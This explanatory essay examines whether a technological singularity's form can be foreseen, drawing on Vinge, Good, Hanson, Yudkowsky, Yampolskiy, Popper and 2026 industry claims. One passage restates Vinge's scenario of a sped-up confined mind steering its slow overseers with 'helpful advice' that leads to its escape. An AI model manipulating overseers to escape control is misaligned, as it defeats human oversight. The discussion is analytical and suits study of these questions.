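# Whether the Specific Form of a Technological Singularity Can Be Predicted in Advance

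## What a technological singularity is, and what predicting its form would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which minds more capable than human ones drive change so fast and so far that earlier models of the world stop working. These minds could be computers or people made more intelligent by technology. Most of the debate has been about whether and when such a period will come. Predicting its form would mean predicting how it comes about, how fast it unfolds, what it produces, how people use those things, who controls them, and what daily life is like afterwards. Some writers think nobody can know any of this beforehand, while others have published year-by-year accounts of it.

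### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann supplied the word "singularity". In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark does not mention thinking machines, and Vinge observes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind.

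The statistician I. J. Good brought intelligence into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The argument gives a mechanism for the explosion but includes almost nothing about the world it would leave behind.

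Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism. In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni* he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, and in 1993 he made the case at length for a NASA symposium. Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He used the black hole comparison to make a point about prediction. The Long Now Foundation explains the metaphor by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would both break down at a singularity. Vinge thought human forecasts would fail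 in a similar way once superhuman minds appeared.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil set firmer dates of 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and 2045 for the singularity, which he describes as a merging of human and machine intelligence. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Kurzweil extrapolated from past trends, whereas Vinge saw the singularity as a limit on prediction.

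### One word, several claims

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term. One is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning and refers to the point when change is fastest and starts to slow down. Another is that progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time. Few if any people believe this, but Sandberg complains that the word's mathematical associations have led some people to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible.

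A more useful classification came from *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a 1998 debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson. In it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that "the singularity" stood for at least three separate things: Verticality (extremely rapid change), Superintelligence (the arrival of minds far beyond the best human ones) and Unpredictability (the claim that nobody can know what comes afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition.

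The three claims can be separated. Suppose engineers perfected molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles almost any object from its molecules, but never built a superintelligence. Bostrom expected progress in that world to be very fast by present standards, but not a singularity, because someone would still have to design all the complicated things the machinery could make. Vinge agreed, and expected progress there to level off. The philosopher Max More accepted superintelligence but doubted the speed, since even a superintelligence would need money, collaborators and physical equipment. Bostrom took the first two claims seriously but was "not at all sure" of the third. He noted that it is a strong claim, because it means that people cannot get knowledge of the later world, not just that they have little of it now.

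Vinge fairly clearly saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and rapid change as a plausible side effect. He never meant that anything becomes infinite. He kept his intuition about unpredictability but, for the purposes of argument, retreated to the milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, divided the field again, this time by school. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a core claim and a strong claim:

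| School | Core claim | Strong claim | What the strong claim implies for a forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones | One can date new technologies with fair precision |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Smarter-than-human minds will make a future different in kind | Only a mind at least as smart could know what such a mind would do | One can predict nothing after that point |
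| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size | The rise is very steep and ends in superintelligence, though not necessarily along a smooth curve |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts what the world will be like in 2099 by extrapolating Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person denies that the world after that point is unpredictable. They also assume that progress will continue at its old pace after machines take over the work from human brains, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny.

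Whether the form of a singularity can be predicted depends largely on whether unpredictability is part of the definition. If it is, nobody can predict a singularity, simply because any upheaval that somebody did predict would not count as one. Chalmers's *The Singularity* leaves unpredictability out of the definition. It defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. On that definition, people can use evidence to argue about what is foreseeable. Even if a singularity is defined as the point where "earlier models stop working", its form may still be predictable, because a better model may be available. Vinge, explaining his metaphor in 1998, described a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary.

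### What would count as a prediction

Vinge deliberately left the details out of his definition. In a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded in *Singularity*, Vinge reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that its progress would be harder to understand. He added that the form of the post-human environment is "not at all specified or restricted". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, repeated that the exact form was not clear and that several were plausible. He was therefore confident about the event but not about its form, which involves several questions that a forecaster could get right or wrong separately.

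Vinge's four possible routes to a singularity are very different from one another, and the AI route divides further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software alone can sustain, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The type of explosion affects its speed, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory, but does not determine it. Vinge thought the decisive change might take a month or two, or a day or two; More thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

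Predicting a product also differs from predicting its use. In 1993 anyone could inspect the Internet, and Vinge guessed that people and machines on it might merge into a kind of group mind, possibly reaching the singularity before any AI project did. The distribution of power is a further question. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one entity or small group takes off alone, from a global one that carries the whole economy along, and two worlds with identical machines could differ in which kind they had. Daily life is perhaps the hardest part to foresee. Bostrom observed in 1998 that a person might know in the abstract what a future world contains without intuitively grasping what living in it would be like.

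The physicist Michael Nielsen, also writing in the 1998 discussion, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". Few predictions are as certain as sunrise, and Nielsen considered a future predictable if we do not give every possible future the same probability. Ruling out some futures therefore counts as prediction too. His example was the American presidential election of 1996. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available evidence justified a very high probability that he would.

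This standard is right but needs one addition. Anyone can confidently assign unequal probabilities, so the probabilities must also prove more accurate than guessing once the outcomes are known. An observer's prediction horizon is the time beyond which their forecasts are no longer better than guessing, and it may differ for each question.

The whole form of a singularity is much harder to predict than any one feature of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six questions (route, speed, products, uses, power, daily life) has four possible answers. There are then 4⁶ = 4,096 possible forms, and a forecaster with no information gives each a probability of about 0.02 per cent. A well-informed forecaster puts 60 per cent on the correct answer to every question. If the questions are independent, that forecaster gives the true combination a probability of 0.6⁶, or about 4.7 per cent.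 This is about 190 times the uninformed forecaster's probability, but it still treats the true combination as unlikely. In reality some of the answers are related, as those on route and speed are, which helps somewhat. Still, a forecaster can be useful on each feature and have very little chance of predicting the whole form correctly.

### The declarations of 2026

During 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* covers the statements up to July. On 20 May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". On 22 July Elon Musk posted that "We are in the Singularity". Sam Altman used nearly the same words in a podcast released on 25 July, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as adding that he had waited for this his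 whole life. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund on 17 October that the singularity was here. In December Altman spoke of the "eve of the singularity", which, taken literally, means that it had not yet begun.

Their claims differed. Hassabis called the current progress of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, a dress rehearsal, so for him the event lies ahead. Musk did not define the term in his post. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman described an exponential curve on which no single moment stands out as the tipping point. That is Yudkowsky's accelerating change, which differs considerably from Good's explosion. Altman had drawn this distinction himself in a June 2025 essay, where he wrote of a "larval version" of recursive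 self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces more capable AI) and said that this differed from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved.

Clark (2026) is the most explicit, defining the singularity in *Import AI 477* as AI speeding up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up. His evidence is that AI systems have begun to work at the frontier of research: in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems of Paul Erdős; in biology, on viruses designed from scratch and new drug candidates; and in robotics, on running laboratory equipment remotely. Clark quotes Vinge in support, but his definition requires only faster progress, whereas Vinge's required a superhuman intellect. Clark's lecture, titled "Inside the Event Horizon", also told an audience of economists and bankers what to expect in the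 coming years, which is possible only if the event horizon does not prevent prediction.

Several researchers doubted that the singularity had arrived. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told *Business Insider* that he did not believe the threshold had been met and that Altman did not really believe it either. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's remark a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but thought that AI still could not keep learning from experience. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* he compared using AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. He also suggested that people might enter a singularity without being able to tell, just as a traveller who falls past a black hole's event horizon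 notices nothing at the time.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant. He tried some possible meanings and found that none fitted, because there is no age of abundance, employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people, and humans could still switch the systems off. Marcus was testing for consequences, whereas Russell and Bostrom were testing for a mechanism, which could operate for years without producing those consequences.

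Shivam suggests that the test of mechanism is at least clear-cut, because a system either improves its successor without human direction or it does not. The evidence in the same article makes it look more like a matter of degree, since much of the loop Good described was running by mid-2026 with people still involved. Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's production systems. In one safety-research experiment, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the available performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said that its models remained much weaker at choosing their own goals.

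### What is already visible if the declarations are right

If Clark is right that the singularity began in 2026, people can already observe part of its form and compare it with what earlier writers expected.

The route was computers, the first of Vinge's four, through general-purpose models from a small number of companies. Vinge ranked this route below amplifying human intelligence, which he thought would very likely be much easier than pure AI. He might, however, have counted a researcher who produces ten times as much code with an AI's help, roughly what Clark reports from inside Anthropic, as an amplified human. The date falls within his window of 2005 to 2030, but the speed does not match his prediction at all. He imagined the old rules disappearing "perhaps in the blink of an eye", whereas Altman describes a curve with no identifiable turning point.

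Some of the products and uses are visible too. Software changed first and most. As AI systems got better at coding, they also got better at breaking into computers, and Clark regards the two skills as inseparable. Altman's 2025 essay predicted that AI systems would produce novel scientific insights by 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for decades, so the essay was right about a product a year ahead. Its next prediction is that robots doing physical work will be commonplace by 2027, and that deadline has not yet passed.

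If Russell is right, all of these are facts about the lead-up to a singularity. They show that people could foresee some of that lead-up, but not whether anyone can foresee what happens once machines improve themselves without human direction.

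## The view that superhuman minds would make the outcome unknowable

Vinge's 1993 argument for a limit on prediction has four steps:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds, and no longer people, will then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds.
3. People cannot model a mind greater than their own.
4. So from that point on, the models that people use to foresee the results of progress will fail.

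Vinge supported the second step with a comparison to evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a new trait only by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can ask "what if" and discard bad ideas before trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations faster still to differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals. This comparison gives a reason to expect large and rapid change, but whether people could understand that change depends on the third step.

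The third step came out of Vinge's work as a writer. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about artificially amplified intelligence. The important sequel would have been about the first amplified human. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference website where Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, quotes Vinge's recollection of trying to write a similar story. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't write down what a much cleverer character would think of without thinking of it first.

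By 1993 Vinge believed that his whole branch of the genre had this problem. "Hard" science-fiction writers try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations now reached the unimaginable soon, rather than millions of years away. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a post-human age, as galactic ones once had.

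A forecast, though, can leave out the particular thoughts, conversations and choices that a story needs. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on an email list, Damien Sullivan imagined people dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities". Science-fiction writers could not imagine stories in that world, but an economist might see only a modest increase in national income.

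### Fast minds and greater minds

Vinge thought some superhuman minds could be understood. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a greater kind. He illustrated the weak sort by asking readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that over a few such years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

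To explain strong superhumanity, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought the result might be different only if someone also rewired the mind. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, in which a mind only runs faster. In a 1998 message that Hanson forwarded, he said uploads, human minds copied onto computers, would also be of the weak kind if only their speed changed. They would look superhuman from outside, but they "would not become much greater within themselves".

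The unknowability claim therefore applies mainly to strong superhumanity. A city of sped-up people might be strange and change quickly, but historians and economists already know a good deal about how human cities work.

Even in 1993, Vinge wrote as if some things about the world after the singularity could be known. He said that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might also copy and merge pieces of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem. He concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated minds that never change. In his example of the prisoner in the house, he also predicted the escape, though he could not say what the helpful advice would be.

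The dog example shows that intelligence involves more than speed, but it does not show that another step as large as the one from dogs to humans exists above us. Vinge relied on a comparison with a different animal for that claim.

### The goldfish and its critics

In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes Vinge's comparison, from about 1997, of Mark Twain with a goldfish. If Twain were brought to 1997 in a time machine, someone could explain to him in a day or two how the world works, and Vinge thought he would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Past technical progress has produced a world that someone from an earlier time could understand once it was explained, but Vinge expected the world after the singularity to be as incomprehensible to people as the world of 1997 would be to a goldfish.

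The comparison is useful because it makes "unknowable" more exact. The test is whether a mind could follow an explanation of the future. Twain could have followed an explanation of 1997, even though that world would have astonished him. But he could not have predicted it in any detail. Predicting a world is a separate ability from understanding an explanation of it, and the goldfish story is about understanding.

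Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, disputed the goldfish comparison. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it cannot think abstractly at all, while humans can. Human language can express an enormous range of claims, including claims about minds very unlike our own, and groups of people already understand and run systems that no single member could. Hanson saw no reason why new concepts of mind could not be explained to people, and pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. If a superintelligence were as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants, he wrote, that would suggest a "terrible failing" of the sciences of mind.

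He was replying there to Sullivan, whose objection was more technical. People who expect human-level AI usually rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper is such a computer. Sullivan found it incoherent to use this thesis to argue that AI is possible and then suppose that the AI will do something no such computer can do.

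Hanson and Sullivan have the stronger argument, within limits. There does seem to be a threshold between minds that can handle abstraction and minds that cannot, with humans and whatever comes later above it and goldfish below. But being above it guarantees only that people could follow an explanation given unlimited time. They might not understand it before the next change made it obsolete, and no one might bother to explain.

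Hal Finney, another member of the email list, asked how well insects cope with humans. He argued that an insect's failure to understand people is not very informative, because insects don't understand anything in the human sense. But evolution has given them a model of the world, and that model, judged on its own terms, often works on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, which is a successful prediction because some humans try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long done well around people. Finney concluded that even if people stand to superhuman minds as ants stand to people, they may still predict some aspects of those minds' behaviour.

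This answers the claim that nothing can be foreseen, but it offers limited comfort. Insects acquired their model of large animals over millions of years, as those with bad models died. Humans have no such history with superhuman minds. The insect's model also leaves out what may matter most to it. A butterfly that reliably dodges a net cannot anticipate that a farmer will plough up the meadow.

### What Vinge kept and what he gave up

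Of the 34 people Hanson invited to comment on the singularity concept, 13 did, and several of them rejected the claim that the outcome would be unknowable. In his replies, Vinge restated Hanson's point that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against it. He kept the strong claim of unknowability as an intuition, but defended only the milder claim that progress would be harder to understand than before, which he called "still very credible".

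Vinge also said that a view like Hanson's had come to seem increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no bigger than a human's. Awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind. A superhuman might then be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, making decisions at the top of a vast organisation of lesser processes. He called this "fairly imaginable". People could perhaps get to know such a creature without ever being able to trace how its intuitions arose.

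Some people on the list went further than Vinge. Dan Clemmensen thought it impossible to assign a probability to any physically possible action by a superintelligence. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that this seemed clearly false if taken literally, and asked for a reason. Clemmensen held the strong claim without exceptions, whereas Vinge freely ranked futures by likelihood.

Another proposal was to replace the word "singularity" with "horizon". A horizon recedes as one walks towards it, and Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity would do the same, because people's understanding would grow as they approached. Vinge replied, in the discussion with Finney and colleagues, that somebody who became greater than human would indeed see a horizon. But ordinary human minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, whereas he expected this change to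 be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, "or a goldfish". He also doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. He wrote that one could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, yet the change is so large that "horizon" seems the wrong word for it.

Vinge's view had changed little in the ten years before a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. In it, Vinge said he believed more strongly than most that people could not see past the event horizon. He allowed that the point might be moot if people became smarter on the way there. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he meant to "ride that curve" and that what was going on would be quite clear to him. That may be true of Moravec's future self, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to make the prediction now, with an unimproved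 brain.

The mild claim that the future would be "qualitatively less understandable" met almost no resistance. Hanson found little in it to object to and said that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would grant that their descendants' world might be very hard to envision after a billion years of further technology. Vinge was suggesting that a comparable change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AIs, and Hanson wanted to see an analysis supporting this.

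Vinge replied to Hanson with the forwarded message, in which he left the form of the post-human world open. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. This is a little harsh, because even the mild claim implies that forecasts should do worse after superhuman minds appear than before. But no particular future could count against the claim, because it rules none out.

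### Why he speculated anyway

Hanson had begged Vinge to rebuke admirers who treated "unknowable" as a reason to stop thinking. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition. He said it was fun, and that if the transition were slow it was "a matter of life and death that we do so", since people would have time to influence the result. He thought scenarios could suggest which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. He did not need them to be consistent with one another, and said his own were not.

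On 15 September 1998, he also ranked the futures he would bet on, though he called the exercise "really foolish". His first choice was a very sudden takeoff out of finely distributed computer systems. His second was that no singularity would happen, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a scenario he expected to bring a very gentle takeoff.

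Vinge's most developed picture of the outcome was in an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, which he offered as one "possible flavor of unknowability". It describes a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them of superhuman power, whose identities constantly merge and divide. He modeled it on bacteria, which pass genes to one another across an immense range of types, and on business corporations, whose knowledge often survives their failure. Competition in such a world might be less deadly than competition between animals, because losers would go on contributing what they knew. In his novels he got around the unknowability differently, by inventing a galaxy with regions called Zones, where he could play with different possibilities for superhuman minds.

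This is less inconsistent than it looks. A person can think each of several pictures is probably wrong, think some are more likely than others, and still find it useful to have considered them all. But that person cannot also say there is no reason to prefer one picture over another.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Yudkowsky gives a more exact account of what people can know about a mind better than theirs, starting from a rule he named after Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were not that good at chess, so in building it they gave up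 the ability to predict its moves unaided.

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win. Yudkowsky calls this odd state of knowledge "Vingean uncertainty", in which an observer of a sufficiently intelligent program is less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. He presents it as a rejection of the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

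The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on the second half of this. Count a win as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and E is 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives an E of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 91 points in the first case and 99 in the second. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, not the position on the board, so it can't predict whether the next move will be with a knight or a bishop.

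An example from Arbital shows that confidence about the result of a game is more than a summary of many small expectations about the moves. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you, having no idea which it will choose, give each a probability of 5 per cent. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you assigned. You have identical expectations about the two players' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

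When Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you should suspect that it has found something you missed and lower your estimate of your own chances, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The difference is that you know Deep Blue selects its moves because they lead to winning. This is also the best reply to Clemmensen, because even an observer who can only assign equal probabilities to every action may have good grounds for predicting where the actions lead.

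*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, gives an example from outside chess. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the car will go at any junction, but he can predict before getting in that it will reach the airport. He can do this without knowing where in the city the journey starts, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives and plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

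The same distinction between moves and results applies to a singularity, and calling its form "unknowable" obscures it. If a superintelligence set out to eliminate a disease, people might reasonably expect the disease to disappear but have no idea whether the method would be a drug, a vaccine or something that has no name today.

However, the comparison with chess makes forecasting look easier than it is, for two reasons. Elo ratings are calculated from past games, and there is no record of results against minds greater than any that have existed. Chess also restricts what the players can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but the novice can be sure that it will not knock the board over. Nobody can be similarly sure about a superintelligence that can act in the wider world, and it may be able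 to cause outcomes that nobody has considered.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents a proof by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what specific actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

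The argument is sound if one reads the conclusion narrowly. It rules out predicting every decision but leaves room for predicting a great many, some of them easily. A chess player whose king is in check and who has only one legal reply will make that reply, and a beginner can predict this as well as a grandmaster can. In very simple and closed games such as noughts and crosses, anyone can learn perfect play, so superhuman play does not exist. Arbital makes the same exception.

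Suppose a beginner correctly predicts 39 of the 40 moves a champion makes in a game and misses only the one that wins it. The proof still holds, because the beginner did not foresee every move and is not as good as the champion. Whether this counts as good forecasting depends on what the forecast was for, since the missed move decided the game. A forecaster of the singularity could likewise be right about most of what superhuman minds do but wrong about the invention that matters.

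Another objection is that someone could predict a mind's decisions without being equally intelligent. A commenter on Arbital's page asked why a person could not work through Deep Blue's program by hand to find its exact moves. In principle a person could, without being any good at chess. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so someone who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The obstacle to prediction is therefore time and computing power rather than logic. This makes little practical difference to a forecaster, because a prediction that arrives six years after the move is useless. The quick alternative, running a copy of the superintelligence to see what it does, requires already having the superintelligence.

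Most importantly, the proof is about actions, while much of what people want to know about a singularity is about results. Yampolskiy himself accepted that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and that one can often predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between.

Predicting the result requires knowing the goal. Suppose a grandmaster plays a child rated 800 points lower and has privately decided to let the child win. The rating formula still gives the grandmaster an expected score of 0.99, but the grandmaster will score 0. Great skill makes a win predictable only if the player is trying to win, and it makes a loss nearly certain if the player is trying to lose. The rules of chess set the aim, and players seldom depart from it, but no rule sets the aims of a superintelligence. If there were several superintelligences with conflicting aims,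 a forecaster would also need to know which of them was strongest. The strong claim is therefore false of superhuman minds in general, but it may describe quite accurately the position of someone who does not know what a particular one is trying to do. Bostrom replied to Vinge in 1998 that people might well know this, because they would give the first superintelligence its values.

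## The view that the uses of new inventions can never be foreseen in detail

Vinge's argument depends on minds greater than ours. Another argument for a limit on prediction would hold even if no such mind ever existed, because it assumes only that people will go on learning things. The philosopher Karl Popper gave its best-known version in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which one can work out its next stages, as Marx thought that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the core of the argument:

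1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who argued that mass starvation would soon be unavoidable because resources were finite and the population was growing. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. Marx had the further problem that his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read them, see which faults he expected to bring capitalism down, and change their practices.

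The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper found this premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". But in the preface that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he admitted that this was not a logical proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, a superintelligence might forecast human discoveries but could not scientifically forecast its own.

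Popper said that the argument rules out predictions only so far as new knowledge may affect the outcome, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he did not accept eclipses as a counterexample because astronomers can predict them thanks to the solar system being isolated and repeating the same motions, and neither is true of human society. According to *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute offered climatology as another counterexample. But climate scientists project temperatures for a given level of emissions, and that level depends partly on what people invent.

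The argument also allows for trends, as long as they aren't mistaken for laws. Popper agreed that trends exist and are useful to know about, but a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Kurzweil's curves are trends in this sense. The argument allows for probabilities and limits as well. Someone who doesn't know how a coin will land can still give heads a probability of one half. Similarly, we can doubt that the discoveries of 2050 will include a perpetual-motion machine, even though we don't know what they will be.

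*Popper and the Course of History*, a philosophy column in Mises Wire, objects that the second premise is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If the term means whatever people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now. The column gives the example of a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't show that anyone will discover something unexpected, though the columnist thinks someone probably will.

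The objection is logically right, and it means that Popper's premise needs evidence about how often discoveries surprise people and whether the surprises affect what a forecaster cares about. According to the column, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it. Similarly, Altman could predict in 2025 that AI would soon produce new scientific insights without having to know which ones.

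### Inventions that already work

Popper's argument is about discoveries not yet made. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that people are bad at foreseeing an invention's effects even after it works. The earlier economist Joseph Schumpeter had encouraged the opposite assumption, that once an innovation succeeds, the big questions are settled and "mere imitators" follow.

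One reason is that inventions usually arrive in a primitive form. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers in the late 1940s, and Rosenberg thinks he was not necessarily far wrong about machines like ENIAC. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Experts can miss even imminent improvements. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because it believed they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

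An invention may also need other inventions before it is much use, as the laser did. Einstein had worked out the physics behind it in 1916, some 45 years before engineers developed it, and it was not an obvious substitute for anything that already existed. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent it. They said that light waves had never been important to communications, so the invention had little bearing on Bell's business.

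To see what the laser could do for telephones, the lawyers would have had to imagine combining it with optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry light. Doctors in the early 1960s already used fibre to look inside the digestive tract, but it was not yet good enough to carry calls. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000, and those of the early 1990s nearly 1.5 million. Rosenberg found that an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, did not discuss fibre optics. Fibre's huge capacity also unexpectedly damaged the prospects of communications satellites.

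People failed to foresee the uses of radio mainly because they judged it by an older technology. Guglielmo Marconi thought of radio as a way to communicate where wires could not go, such as between ships. He expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to buy it for sending private messages from one point to another. In 1915 J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, likewise said that the wireless telephone would mainly extend the wire system. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because he knew of no other occasion on which one person regularly addressed a mass public.

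But David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant without much education, did foresee that radio could bring news and music into every household, and his vision prevailed under his leadership of RCA after the First World War. The claim that uses can "never" be foreseen is therefore too strong. However, a forecaster who had heard both men would have had little reason to trust Sarnoff over the chief engineer of a telephone company.

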